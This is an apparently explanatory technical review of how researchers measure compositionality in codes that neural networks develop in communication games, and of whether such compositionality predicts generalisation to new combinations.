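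Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, combine this safeguard with a flexible rule in a method they call approximate compositional reconstruction. In their games, the sender describes a concept that covers a set of objects. The concept can be simple, like "red", or complex, like "red and triangle", "blue or rectangle" or "not green". The sender therefore produces real messages for "red", whereas with TRE the researcher has to infer a vector for it.

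The method first trains a small language model for each simple concept to imitate the sender's messages about it, because a sender may use several messages for one concept. It then freezes these models and trains one network for each of the operators "and", "or" and "not". For "red and triangle", for example, it samples a message for "red" and a message for "triangle", feeds both to the "and" network, and trains that network to produce the sender's message for "red and triangle". The network can reorder, drop or replace symbols. Unlike the sums of fractional vectors in TRE, the network's output is a real message that the researcher can send to the receiver.

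Mu and Goodman left 20% of the "and" and "or" concepts out of this training, then had the operators compose messages for them. They checked how closely these messages resembled the sender's own and whether the receiver could act on them. In one game, the receiver classified objects with 70% accuracy from the composed messages, compared with 84% from the sender's own and 56% from messages for the most similar other concept. They included the last comparison because an operator could do fairly well by repeating a message it had seen for a similar concept.

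Mu and Goodman acknowledge that the remaining gap may have arisen because the operators failed to learn the sender's rule or because the sender didn't follow one consistently. The operators are also neural networks, so showing that "and" works on new concepts doesn't explain how it works. In one code, the message for "yellow and triangle" joined symbols from the messages for "yellow" and "triangle", much as English would, but the message for "green and triangle" used symbols from "green" and none from "triangle". The learned operator predicted both messages better than the baselines did, even though a symbol-by-symbol reading of the second would have missed the triangle.

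## Whether the measures recognise codes whose structure is known

Researchers usually apply these measures to learned codes, whose true degree of compositionality is unknown. A measure deserves more trust if it gives high scores to codes designed to be compositional and low scores to codes designed not to be. Korbak and colleagues ran this test in 2020 with seven measures and nine constructed codes for objects with one of 25 colours and one of 25 shapes.

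They suspected that most measures work only for what they call trivial compositionality, in which the meaning of a message is the overlap of the meanings of its parts, as in "blue circle" but not "good cook". One of the nine codes is trivially compositional, six are supposed to combine meanings in less simple ways, and two are baselines without structure. The examples below come from small versions of the codes printed in the paper.

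| Code | How the sender forms a message | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | One letter for the colour, then one for the shape, with no letter serving for both | blue square: hf |
| Order-sensitive | The same, but each letter means a colour in first position and a shape in second | blue square: dd |
| Negation | There are only two shapes, and x means box while !x means circle | blue box: ax; blue circle: a!x |
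| Context-sensitive | The situation determines whether the sender names the colour, the shape or both | blue square: e, c or ec |
| Entangled | Colours and shapes have numbers; the first letter gives colour minus shape, the second colour plus shape | green circle: if |
| Rotated | Difference and sum again, with other letters | green circle: dh |
| Diagonal | The first letter gives colour plus shape; the second gives the shape's number or the highest colour number minus this colour's number, whichever is smaller | green circle: hj |
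| Holistic | Every object gets its own arbitrary message | blue square: ia |
| Random | Each letter is an independent random draw | blue square: fj |

Almost all the measures gave the simple code a high score and the two baselines low ones. Only TRE gave high scores to all six of the other codes. Of those six, posdis, bosdis, topsim, context independence and conflict count recognised at most the negation and order-sensitive codes, and conflict count is undefined for the negation and context-sensitive codes. A new receiver's accuracy on objects left out of its training was low for all six except the order-sensitive code.

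The entangled code shows why the other measures fail. Like Code 3, it mixes colour and shape in both letters, so its posdis is 0 and its topsim on a grid of 625 objects is about −0.07, close to the score of an arbitrary code.

The six codes are less varied than they look. The order-sensitive code works like Code 1, which most people would call simple. The printed versions of the entangled and rotated codes are the same code with different letters. In both, a message still stands for the overlap of two sets, although the sets are unusual. The green circle, for example, is the only object in both the set with a difference of 0 and the set with a sum of 2. These codes therefore have low posdis for the same reason as Code 3, which is that the researcher listed colours and shapes instead of sums and differences. Negation is a better example of non-trivial composition, because no set of objects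 could be the meaning of "!".

Other researchers want a wider range of test cases. *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer* (2022) calls topsim too rigid because it ignores context, morphology and argument structure (who did what to whom). None of the nine codes has argument structure. They also differ in kind rather than degree, so they can't show whether a score rises steadily with compositionality. *Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (Jakubauskaitė, Alhama and Le, 2024) describes ongoing work on grammars that range from minimally to highly compositional, some with case marking or words with several meanings.

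### Why TRE passed

Korbak and colleagues tried three combining functions for TRE. Plain addition did about as well as the function with the learned matrices A and B, which they used in the main comparison. The third, a small neural network, was so flexible that it rebuilt even the random and holistic codes with little error, yet the context-sensitive code still scored poorly. TRE's success therefore depended on a combining function flexible enough to fit the six lawful codes but not the two arbitrary ones. The researchers could check their choice only because they already knew which codes were lawful.

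Code 3 also consists of a sum and a difference, but fitting it by addition gave the worst possible error in the previous section. The entangled code did well with addition for two reasons.

One is that Korbak and colleagues measured error differently. Instead of requiring the vectors to add up to the message, they treated the total as a set of votes. Each colour and each shape gives every letter a score, and the fit is good if the right letter gets the highest total by a wide margin. Suppose colour number c gives letter number s the score cs − s²/4, and shape number h gives it hs − s²/4. The total is

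(c + h)s − s²/2,

which is highest when s = c + h. The right letter therefore always wins, although no sum of vectors could reproduce these messages exactly.

The other reason is that the sums in the entangled code do not wrap round. The formula is modular, but the printed version has ten letters for five colours and five shapes, so no two sums share a letter. In Code 3 some sums do share a letter, and voting fails because each letter in first position occurs once with every colour and once with every shape. Whatever scores the colours and shapes give each letter, the totals for the right letters have the same average as the totals for all letters, so the right letter cannot win every time. The best the optimiser can do is treat the three letters as equally likely. This version of TRE would therefore rank Code 3 below the arbitrary Code 2, even though it gives a high score to a code that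 differs from Code 3 only in having more letters.

### How far the measures agree on learned codes

If the measures all tracked the same property, they would rank learned codes in a similar order. Across all their successful runs, Chaabouni and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.08 between topsim and posdis, 0.38 between topsim and bosdis, and, as mentioned earlier, 0.31 between posdis and bosdis. All three are statistically significant, which they call reassuring, but at a correlation of 0.08, a code's rank on topsim is almost no help in predicting its rank on posdis. Codes with different structures can also get the same score on one measure. Two of their handwritten codes have a topsim of 0.75, but one scores 0.79 on posdis and 0.13 on bosdis, while the other scores 0.43 on posdis and 1 on bosdis.

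These correlations pool runs with very different channels. Topsim and bosdis are the two scores that fall as channel capacity grows, so part of their agreement may come from capacity alone. Pooling can also hide agreement. In one setting, with two attributes of 100 values and messages of three symbols from a vocabulary of 100, topsim and posdis each had a correlation of 0.87 with the speed at which new receivers learned the codes. Their correlation with each other must therefore have been at least 0.51. Their rankings of the codes in that setting were fairly similar, so mixing channels probably explains much of why the pooled correlation was only 0.08.

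### Synonyms, homonyms and free word order

Conklin and Smith (2023), in *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks*, offer another explanation for the low scores of learned codes. They argue that the usual measures test for regularity, meaning one expression for each part of a meaning and one meaning for each expression. Human languages are compositional but not regular in this sense. English has synonyms, such as "loves" and "adores", and homonyms, such as "bank". Basque speakers can say either *Ollie Ernest ikusi zuen* or *Ollie ikusi zuen Ernest* for "Ollie saw Ernest". "Went" fuses an action with a tense, but people still combine it freely with other words.

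Each kind of variation worsens at least one score. Synonyms, free word order and entanglement did so in earlier examples, and homonyms worsen residual entropy.

Conklin and Smith therefore measure variation separately, with four scores that run from 0 for a regular code to 1 for a maximally variable one. Conklin's 2025 thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings*, reprints the paper as a chapter and sets out the formulas. All four start from a table of how often each symbol occurs in each position when the input has a particular value, such as red. The synonymy of a value v is

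synonymy(v) = minⱼ H(sⱼ | v) / log V,

where sⱼ is the symbol in position j and V is the vocabulary size. The score for the code is the average over all values. The other three scores vary this calculation:

- Homonymy uses the uncertainty about the value when the symbol is known.
- Word-order freedom averages the entropies over all values of an attribute before taking the lowest position, so it is low if, for example, every colour has its symbol in the same place.
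- Entanglement compares these averages for two attributes and is high if both attributes affect the same positions equally.

These are the scores for some of the small codes from earlier sections:

| Code | Synonymy | Homonymy | Word-order freedom | Entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code 1 with synonyms | 0.39 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Separate letters, free order | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 |
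| Code 2: holistic | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Code 3: entangled but lawful | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scores also respond to kinds of variation other than the ones they are named after. The code with free order has no synonyms, but its synonymy is 0.69 because the letter for red can appear in either position, which leaves each position uncertain. Code 1 with synonyms has a fixed order, but its word-order freedom is 0.39. Code 3 has exactly one message for each object but still has the maximum synonymy score. Code 2 looks moderately regular only because the grid is so small. On a large grid, an arbitrary code scores close to 1 on every measure, as Code 3 does here.

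In the thesis's experiment, networks communicated about 15,625 simple sentences, each with one of 25 subjects, 25 verbs and 25 objects. They could use up to six letters from an alphabet of 26. The codes of the smallest networks averaged between 0.46 and 0.54 on the four scores, compared with about 0.99 for a random code. Their posdis was 0.24. Their topsim was 0.21, which is less poor than it sounds because a perfectly regular code for the same sentences scored only 0.62. Among the smallest networks, even the code with the freest word order tended to put the verb first, the subject in the middle and the object last.

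The argument is convincing for synonyms and free word order, because a reader can still work out the message from its parts. Homonyms matter little as long as the rest of the message makes their meaning clear. The argument is less convincing for entanglement. *Information Structure in Mappings* accepts that a code in which every position carries every attribute would not be compositional, while Korbak and colleagues count such a code as compositional because it follows a rule. The variation scores cannot resolve this disagreement, because they do not distinguish Code 3 from a random code.

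These scores also do not establish that the learned codes are compositional. Conklin and Smith infer compositionality from the networks' success with new sentences, then use the scores to explain why other measures failed to detect it. Their conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that success with new inputs requires composition.

### Attributes fused into one symbol

In *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2026) study fusion, a form of entanglement common in human languages. They subtract ordinary topsim from fused topsim, which treats two attributes as one. A positive difference suggests fusion.

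For example, three verbs that can each occur in two persons and two tenses make 12 inputs. One code has a letter for the verb followed by one of four endings, one for each pairing of person and tense. Its ordinary topsim is 0.81, because changing both person and tense still changes only one letter. Its fused topsim, which treats person and tense as a single attribute with four values, is 1, a difference of +0.19. A code with a separate letter for each of the three attributes has an ordinary topsim of 1 and a fused topsim of 0.81, a difference of −0.19.

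The measure also worked on the larger codes that Gilberti and colleagues constructed:

| Constructed code | Topsim | Fused minus ordinary topsim |
|---|---|---|
| Separate blocks joined end to end | 0.63 | −0.24 |
| Separate blocks with their symbols interleaved | 0.62 | −0.24 |
| Separate blocks of varying length | 0.45 | −0.13 |
| Fused | 0.24 | +0.18 |
| Random | 0 | 0 |

The fused code had structure that a network could use, although ordinary topsim would make it look mostly arbitrary. New receivers learned it in about 29 passes through the data, compared with about five for the code with blocks joined end to end and over 100 for the random code. The researchers call a code fusional if its fused topsim is at least as high as its ordinary topsim. One weakness of this definition is that a random code also meets it, so a difference near zero between the two scores means little when ordinary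 topsim is also near zero.

Learned codes showed weaker signs of fusion. With three attributes of 16 values each, topsim averaged 0.34 and fell by 0.04 when the researchers fused the best pair. They then imitated verbs by giving one attribute 42 values, like a set of verb roots, and the others two or three. Fusion lowered topsim by 0.01 with attributes of 42, 2 and 3 values. With attributes of 42, 2, 2 and 2 values, topsim was only 0.09, but fusion raised it by 0.04.

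In the setting with 42, 2 and 3 values, the two small attributes were the best pair to fuse in six of the eight codes. Fusing this pair also adds the fewest symbols. It requires six symbols instead of five, while fusing the 42 roots with the two-valued attribute requires 84 instead of 44. Human languages fuse grammatical features with each other far more often than with roots. The evidence that the networks did the same is suggestive at best, because the differences are small and taking the best of several pairs raises fused topsim by chance.

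### A code with a rule but no slots

The measures can also be tested on codes that language models devised and described in words. Anand and colleagues set up two games in which an optimiser rewrote the models' prompts, so in successful runs the prompts contained the code in plain text. In the first game, both prompts gave each of eight letters its own block of three binary symbols. The measures were consistent with this description: posdis was 0.85, and for a given letter in a given place, the sender used its usual block for 95% of objects. With these prompts, the receiver identified 91% of new objects. It would have identified 59% if it had only matched repeated letters with repeated blocks.

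In the second game, messages were one binary symbol too short for separate blocks. A place-value code does fit, because there are 216 objects and 256 messages. The sender numbers the six letters from 0 to 5, reads the three-letter object as a number in base 6 and writes that number in binary. For example, k, b and q stand for 3, 5 and 4, so the object kbq is

3 × 36 + 5 × 6 + 4 = 142,

which is 10001110 in binary. With w for 1 and p for 0, the message is wpppwwwp.

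Only four of seven attempts produced a sender that mostly followed this rule. When Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the receiver's prompt, one of ten receivers learned the whole rule and identified 88% of new objects, while the other nine averaged 14%, with chance at 5%. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompt, all four receivers succeeded, averaging 87%. One unsuccessful prompt contained instructions to split the message into groups of three, three and two symbols and find a letter in each, although the code has no such groups. A receiver that was given the sender's rule scored 97%, so the failures were not due to a lack of ability. These models had learned about number bases before the game, so the result is not evidence that networks starting from nothing would invent such a code.

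Most measures respond to only part of the place-value rule:

- **Posdis** is 0.33 for a perfect version of the code. The last symbol scores 1, because it depends only on whether the third letter's number is odd. The first two score about 0.81 and 0.53, because they depend mainly on the first letter. The other five average about 0.06.
- **Topsim** is only 0.18, as mentioned earlier.
- **Residual entropy** cannot reach its best value of 0. Each letter needs at least three binary symbols of its own, and there are only eight for three letters.
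- **TRE** with addition can rebuild the last symbol but not the one before it. That symbol is 1 if the second letter's number is odd or the third letter's number is 2 or 3, but not both, and no adding of votes can express "but not both". If the researcher supplies the base conversion as the combining function, the error falls to zero.
- **The description-length ratio** should be well above its minimum, because the rule is short, but only if the network that estimates it can learn to convert between bases.

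Anand and colleagues also wrote a measure for this family of codes. It tries eight ways of reading the strings as numbers, from either end and with either message symbol as 1. For each, it finds the best-fitting numbers for the letters and calculates the share of objects whose messages match. The average score was 0.94 for the four senders that had settled on the rule and 0.06 for the three that had not. The measure separates the two groups clearly, but only someone who already suspected a place-value code would have thought to use it. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that a low score does not rule out other systematic codes.

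### Choosing a measure

No measure suits every lawful code, so the choice of measure depends on the structure a researcher suspects. Whichever measure they choose, they need to compare the code's score with the scores of scrambled versions of the same code.

| Suspected structure | Suitable measure | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One position for each attribute | Posdis or conflict count | Synonyms and check symbols lower posdis |
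| Several positions for an attribute, or synonyms | Residual entropy | Arbitrary codes can score well when messages are long and inputs are few |
| Separate letters for each attribute, in any order | Bosdis, or topsim with Jaccard similarity | Codes that reuse letters in different positions score badly |
| Two attributes fused into one symbol | Fused topsim, alongside ordinary topsim | A random code also shows no drop |
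| Negation, or meaning that depends on context | TRE with a simple combining function | A function that is too flexible also fits arbitrary codes |
| A particular arithmetic rule | TRE with that rule, or a fit such as the place-value measure | A low score rules out only the rule tested |
| Some rule, but nobody knows which | Description length | The network that estimates it may fail to learn the rule |

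## Whether success on new combinations shows that a code is compositional

Since no measure suits every lawful code, some researchers call a code compositional if networks can use it to communicate about combinations held out of training. Chaabouni and colleagues object that passing this test doesn't explain how the code makes such communication possible. They also found codes that pass the test but score low on all three of their measures.

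The argument for the test is that arbitrary labels for 9,000 of 10,000 objects give no information about the labels of the other 1,000. Even a receiver that chose only among those 1,000 would be right about once in a thousand times. Networks that identify nearly all of them must therefore share some regularity that extends beyond the training examples.

The argument against the test is that a code can have this regularity without having a symbol for each feature. The rule behind Code 3, for example, also covers unseen objects. The regularity can be looser than a rule when the task only requires a comparison. This probably explains why non-compositional codes did nearly as well as compositional ones in Kaszyński's physics experiment.

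Both arguments can be right, because success on new combinations may require some regularity in the code without requiring separate symbols for separate features. Separate symbols are necessary if no code succeeds without them, and sufficient if every code that has them succeeds. The experiments bear on these two claims in different ways.

### Generalisation on small and large grids

Chaabouni and colleagues trained pairs of recurrent networks, which write and read messages one symbol at a time, on 90% of the combinations in each grid, usually with ten runs per setting. They tested only pairs that got more than 99.9% of the training items right, so any pair that failed on new combinations had still learned the training items.

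Accuracy on new combinations rose with the number of inputs, with a rank correlation of 0.86. With two attributes of ten values each, the networks identified none of the new combinations, and smaller networks did no better. With two attributes of 100 values each, the networks identified most of the new combinations. Chaabouni and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from experiments with few inputs that ordinary networks can't generalise. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) reports a similar effect outside communication games, where more data and larger models are enough for networks to generalise compositionally, provided that training covers the range of tasks well.

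A larger grid also provides more training examples. To separate the effects of grid size and number of examples, Chaabouni and colleagues drew 10,000 objects from grids of three sizes and again trained on 90% of them. Accuracy on new combinations was 92.7% when the objects made up the whole grid, 66.7% when they were about half of a grid with 140 values per attribute, and 22.8% when they were a quarter of a grid with 200. The researchers conclude that networks need to see each value paired with many values of the other attribute. In training, each value had about 90 such partners on the smallest grid, 64 on the middle one and 45 on the largest. But each extra partner also adds an example of the value, so the experiment can't show whether accuracy depends on the variety of partners or on the number of examples of each value.

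### Whether higher scores went with better generalisation

Chaabouni and colleagues then checked whether the codes that generalised better were also more compositional. In each of 141 settings, each with its own grid and channel, they correlated accuracy on new combinations with posdis, bosdis and topsim. At least one of the three correlations was significant (p < 0.01) in only four settings, about as many as chance would produce.

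This is weaker evidence against a link than it appears. With ten runs, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at that level, so the test would miss a true correlation of 0.5 about nine times in ten. Accuracy also hardly varies on grids where almost every run succeeds or almost every run fails, so a score has little variation to predict there.

The individual codes are better evidence. In one setting, with two attributes of 100 values and messages of three symbols from a vocabulary of 100, codes with over 98% accuracy on new combinations had posdis scores from 0.02 to 0.72, bosdis from 0.03 to 0.40 and topsim from 0.11 to 0.64. A single code that generalises with a posdis near zero shows that networks don't need a separate position for each attribute. It doesn't show that they can generalise without a rule, because all three measures give low scores to some codes that follow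 one.

The researchers also asked whether a high score was sufficient for generalisation. Across all settings, 90% of the codes with a posdis above 0.5 had an accuracy above 80% on new combinations, compared with 50% for bosdis and 11% for topsim. They conclude that positional disentanglement is sufficient, or at least makes generalisation very likely. However, these percentages combine grids of different sizes, and size strongly affects success. It would be fairer to compare codes with high and low posdis on the same grid, and on large grids codes with low posdis often succeed too. The low figure for topsim may partly reflect small grids with small channels, where topsim tends to be higher and networks rarely generalise.

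### Inside two codes that generalise

Chaabouni and colleagues examined two codes from the setting with 100 values per attribute. Both had over 99% accuracy on new combinations, but their posdis scores were 0.70 and 0.05. The researchers shuffled symbols across messages, either in one position or in all positions but one, and recorded how often the original receiver still identified each attribute.

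| Change to the messages | Posdis 0.70: attribute 1 | Posdis 0.70: attribute 2 | Posdis 0.05: attribute 1 | Posdis 0.05: attribute 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only position 1 intact | 1% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| Only position 2 intact | 1% | 68% | 4% | 4% |
| Only position 3 intact | 89% | 1% | 8% | 5% |
| Position 1 shuffled | 89% | 69% | 31% | 18% |
| Position 2 shuffled | 100% | 3% | 30% | 25% |
| Position 3 shuffled | 1% | 100% | 15% | 20% |

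The code with the higher posdis is the example of "leaky disentanglement" described earlier, in which positions 2 and 3 specialise and position 1 resolves the ambiguous cases. When the researchers shuffled position 1, the receiver identified both attributes 61% of the time. This is about the product of its accuracies on each attribute (0.89 × 0.69), so errors on the two attributes seem to be unrelated.

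The researchers confirmed the role of position 1 by calculating how strongly each symbol indicates its most likely value. Position 1 indicated the second attribute more strongly in messages where position 2 was a poor guide to it. It also indicated the first attribute more strongly when position 3 was a poor guide to that one. A new combination therefore poses no special difficulty, because the receiver can use the two specialised positions as it would for any object and rely on position 1 when they are not enough.

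In the code with a posdis of 0.05, the receiver is right at most 8% of the time when it has only one position to go on. With one position shuffled, it is still right 15% to 31% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing, so any two positions together rule out many values. Measured by mutual information, each position carries 37% to 47% of the information needed to identify either attribute, compared with about 12% for randomly assigned symbols, so the code is not arbitrary. Posdis is near zero because each position conveys similar amounts about both attributes. Chaabouni and colleagues call the code's use of position inscrutable, and nobody has written down a rule for it.

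### Teaching the codes to new receivers

The original receiver learned while the code was developing, so its success may depend partly on how it and the sender adapted to each other. To test the codes without the original receivers, Chaabouni and colleagues ran 30 games with two attributes of 100 values each and kept the sender-receiver pairs with at least 80% accuracy on new combinations. They froze each sender and trained new receivers on its messages. Some new receivers were the same size as the original, some had a tenth as many hidden units, and some were feed-forward networks, which read the whole message at once.

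More compositional codes were easier for these receivers to learn. With three positions and 100 symbols, the correlation between posdis and learning speed was 0.87 for receivers of the original size, 0.71 for the small ones and 0.35 for the feed-forward ones. Its correlations with accuracy on new combinations were 0.80, 0.55 and 0.50. Bosdis and topsim gave almost the same results. The correlations were weaker when messages were long, and most were not significant with 12 positions and 50 symbols.

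The compositionality scores therefore predicted how well new receivers generalised, though not how well the original ones did. This is probably because each original receiver had already adapted to the irregularities in its sender's code, which a new receiver has to learn from examples. The codes may also have differed in other ways that affected learning, so the correlations don't prove that compositionality made them easier to learn. But if other networks need to learn a code, its compositionality scores are more informative than its success with the original receiver.

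### Codes written by hand

Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, wrote the codes themselves and trained only the receiver. Their inputs had two attributes with 31 values each, and they held out a random fifth of the 961 combinations. One code gave each attribute its own position, like Code 1. The other sent the difference and the sum of the two attributes modulo 31, like Code 3.

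Each receiver had to report the two attributes, report their difference and sum, or calculate another pair of modular combinations. These are the results on new combinations for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. A GRU, another type, gave nearly the same results.

| Code | Report the attributes | Report difference and sum | Calculate other combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position per attribute | 97% | 6% | 0% |
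| Difference and sum | 8% | 97% | 0% |

Each of the two codes worked well when the receiver could copy its symbols one for one to the output, but not when the receiver had to do arithmetic. Kharitonov and Baroni conclude that a compositional code has no advantage independent of the task. They suggest that researchers might aim directly for codes that are quick to learn and generalise well, rather than for compositionality.

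Code 3 follows an exact two-line rule, and the receiver learned every training item, but it got only 8% of new combinations right (first column). A code can follow a rule without the receiver discovering it, so failure on new combinations does not show that a code is arbitrary.

Some mixed features are easier to separate. In a second experiment, Kharitonov and Baroni's receiver had to locate points in a circle. One code sent the two coordinates, and the other first rotated the axes by 45 degrees, so each symbol carried equal information about both coordinates. The receiver learned both codes at about the same rate and located new points about equally well, because the last layer of a neural network can easily undo a rotation. But new points usually lie close to training points, so this is an easier test than a new pairing of colour and shape. The mixtures in learned codes are probably closer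 to the rotation than to modular arithmetic, because training adjusts the sender to produce messages its receiver can decode.

Perkins tested more kinds of rule by disguising a code that has a block of symbols for each of five attributes. One disguise replaces each symbol with the sum of that symbol and all those before it, modulo the vocabulary size. The disguised code scored low on the usual measures. A two-layer LSTM took 4.6 times as long to learn it as to learn the original code, but over 20 times as long to learn an arbitrary one.

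Perkins taught people codes built from English abbreviations for 25 coloured shapes, with three combinations held out. With a simplified version of the same code, they got only 2% of the held-out combinations right, compared with 70% for a code in which one attribute determined the order of the words. Perkins therefore distinguishes "generalizable" compositionality, which allows generalisation, from "human" compositionality, which people can use. He measured the networks' learning speed rather than their accuracy on held-out combinations, so the evidence that they generalise with such codes is indirect.

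### A test with a rarely seen value

Auersperger and Pecina accept that an arbitrary task can favour an arbitrary-looking code, but they argue that the features that matter in the world recur across many situations and tasks. They also think that random test sets are too easy to reveal the benefits of compositionality. They made one of 100 values rare, so that it appeared only twice in each position in training. The architecture that Chaabouni and colleagues used then failed completely on the 196 other pairs that contained this value.

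They repeated the experiment with an architecture that had done well on SCAN, a benchmark that tests networks on new combinations of simple commands. The architecture uses attention, which lets a network focus on different parts of a sequence at each step. These are the averages over 20 runs of each architecture.

| Architecture | Ordinary new combinations | New combinations with the rare value | Posdis | Bosdis | Topsim |
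|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91% | 0% | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| With attention | 98% | 42% | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.83 |

No run with a low posdis or topsim succeeded on the rare value, and many runs with high scores also failed. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient for good generalisation, the opposite of what Chaabouni and colleagues found.

The evidence that success on new combinations requires a compositional code is limited. All the successes came from one architecture, which also tends to produce codes with high posdis and topsim. Another architecture might handle the rare value with a code that mixes features in a way its receiver can easily undo.

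The evidence that a compositional code does not guarantee success on new combinations depends on what counts as a failure. In most failures, the receiver identified the ordinary value correctly but replaced the rare one with the same wrong value, regardless of which ordinary value accompanied it. Accuracy clustered near 0%, 50% and 100%, depending on whether the pair of networks handled the rare value in neither position, one or both. The networks kept the two features apart but had not learned the word for one value.

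The scores could hardly have detected this problem, because Auersperger and Pecina calculated them on the test pairs with the rare value. A sender that consistently used another value's symbol for the rare one would score nearly the same as one that used the right symbol. The maximum posdis is also lower than usual on these pairs. Each pair contains the rare value exactly once, so a symbol that identifies one attribute also shows whether the other has the rare value. In a code with one position per attribute, each position has an entropy of 4.31 bits and carries 1 bit about the other attribute, so posdis is (4.31 − 1)/4.31, or 0.77. The average of 0.71 is close to this maximum.

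Auersperger and Pecina also trained receivers on a hand-designed code with a fixed word for each value, though the words varied in length. The original type of receiver identified 44% of the new combinations that contained the rare value, and a smaller version identified 81%. Both used the same code, so the difference came from the receiver.

Auersperger's doctoral thesis, *Compositionality and Disentanglement* (2026), later measured structure by inferring grammars from the messages. Structured codes generalised better when training conditions were constrained, but this does not support the claim that every code that generalises is compositional.

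Conklin and Smith instead blame the measures, which count variation as a lack of compositionality. In *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks*, they found that more regular codes generalised better early in training, but the relation faded once the codes were regular enough. Researchers who examine only finished codes could therefore miss it.

*Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a review, attributes the lack of correlation between topsim and generalisation in Chaabouni and colleagues' study to a flaw in topsim. That claim is too strong, because posdis and bosdis didn't correlate with generalisation either. Conklin and Smith's study can't confirm that compositionality causes success on new sentences, because they assume a link between the two.

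### Using learned codes for other tasks

Xu and colleagues tested whether learned codes help with tasks the codes weren't developed for. They trained autoencoders on 10% of the images in dSprites and in a version of MPI3D with real photographs. Some autoencoders compressed each image into a message of about ten symbols. The others were β-VAEs and β-TCVAEs, which compress each image into a list of numbers and have a setting, β, that pushes each number to represent a separate factor.

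They then froze the autoencoders and trained simple linear models to predict shape, position and the other factors from a few hundred labelled images. The test images had new combinations of factors. For each autoencoder, the linear models used one of three inputs: the layer before the bottleneck, the message or list of numbers, or the layer after the bottleneck.

In the autoencoders with discrete messages, linear models did poorly on the raw symbols but well on the vectors that the decoder computed from them, which gave the best results overall. In the other autoencoders, more pressure to separate the factors made generalisation worse, and generalisation was usually best with no pressure. Higher separation scores were not associated with better generalisation, and for the discrete codes, generalisation correlated only weakly with topsim.

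These results show that the messages carried usable information about new combinations, but not that individual symbols stood for factors. The decoder, a recurrent network, could have separated information mixed across symbols before passing it to the linear model. A linear model is also a poor test of raw messages, since even a regular code may need a more flexible model to decode it if its words vary in length. Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers who want generalisation should test for it directly.

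A network that generates images can also fail to generalise even when its features are separate. *Compositional Generalization Requires More Than Disentangled Representations* (2025) argues that separating the factors in a network's internal representation does not automatically enable it to build new combinations. The network that uses the representation has to keep the factors separate too.

### Sending rules instead of objects

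In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, from September 2026, Cristiano Capone had networks communicate about rules for transforming small coloured grids. Each rule, such as a reflection followed by a change of colour, is a sequence of one to three operations from a set of 30. A speaker is given two to four examples of a grid before and after the rule is applied. It sends eight symbols to an executor, which is not given the examples and must apply the rule to a new grid.

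An audit found that only six of the 212 held-out pairs of operations were really new. All six also occurred within training sequences of three, so Capone tested composition on triples. The audit compared every held-out triple with every training rule on 19 specially designed grids and 2,000 random ones, allowing for the rotations, reflections and colour changes used in training. Only 100 of the 300 triples were new. In one kind of duplicate, the first step changes every cell of one colour to another, and a later step is meant to recolour cells of the original colour. None are left by then, so the triple has the same effect as a pair.

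On the 100 new triples, the executor produced exactly the right grid 19.1% of the time when the speaker learned from the executor's error gradient, and 15.8% when it learned from reward alone. When the speaker could send vectors of real numbers instead of symbols, accuracy was 19.2%, so using discrete symbols barely reduced the accuracy of the gradient-trained networks. These results required training the part of the speaker that interprets the examples separately. When the networks learned everything together, accuracy was only 7.7% with gradients and 1.7% with reward, so a low score on new triples can also come from poor perception.

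New executors could also learn the codes by training on a frozen speaker's messages. They solved 15% of the new triples with the gradient code and 11% to 12% with the reward code, but only 0.4% when Capone shuffled the messages between rules. Arbitrary labels could not produce this success, but success may not always require combining all three operations. A new triple can have the same effect on a particular grid as a familiar rule, for instance if one of its steps changes nothing.

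The usual signs of composition were almost absent. Posdis was near zero, topsim was low, and the message for a pair of operations contained the usual message for one of them in only 4% of cases under reward and 2% under gradient, compared with about 1% by chance. This last test is strict, because the usual message for a single operation already fills all eight positions. A code that shortened its words to fit two into one message would fail it. Capone concludes that both codes compose "by some other route", but does not identify the route.

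The two training methods also produced different kinds of code. The speaker trained with reward used the same message for an operation 87% of the time, but many rules shared a message, so its code works like a short list of labels. The speaker trained with gradients used the same message only 56% of the time, but its messages for the same rule were usually similar. Capone measured the difference with 239 types of rule from ARC, a set of grid puzzles. On the gradient code, a decoder that looked for the most similar known message identified the rule 42% of the time, while one that required an exact match did so 22% of the time. Both decoders scored 9% on the reward code.

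Reward training could also fail altogether. When the speaker learned only from reward and saw single operations, pairs and triples from the start, it began to send nearly the same message for every rule, and the executor solved only 2.3% of the new triples. Once the messages are uninformative, the executor learns to ignore them, and the speaker gets no reward for varying them. The 15.8% came from speakers that learned single operations first, then pairs and then triples. Adding a term to the training objective that favours different messages for different inputs worked almost as well, giving 15.0% without this staging. Gradient-trained speakers kept their messages distinct with or without staging, and reward-trained speakers did so without staging on a second set of 17 operations.

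Across 50 reward-trained runs, the share of new triples that the executor solved had a rank correlation of 0.92 with how often a decoder could identify the triple from the message. Messages that varied more without identifying the rule more often helped little. An executor that has not seen the examples can't reliably apply a rule that the message doesn't identify. We would therefore expect this correlation for any informative code, whether or not its messages have a separate part for each operation.

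## What makes training produce a compositional code or a holistic one

Researchers disagree about whether compositional codes arise by default, by chance or only under constraints. Around 2017, several papers reported that networks trained only to succeed at a task developed interpretable codes, many of them compositional. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) replied in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* that networks develop such codes only when the experimenter restricts how they can communicate. Chaabouni and colleagues concluded that the need to generalise does not produce a compositional code, but that networks may develop one by chance, and that such a code then has an advantage because new learners pick it up more easily.

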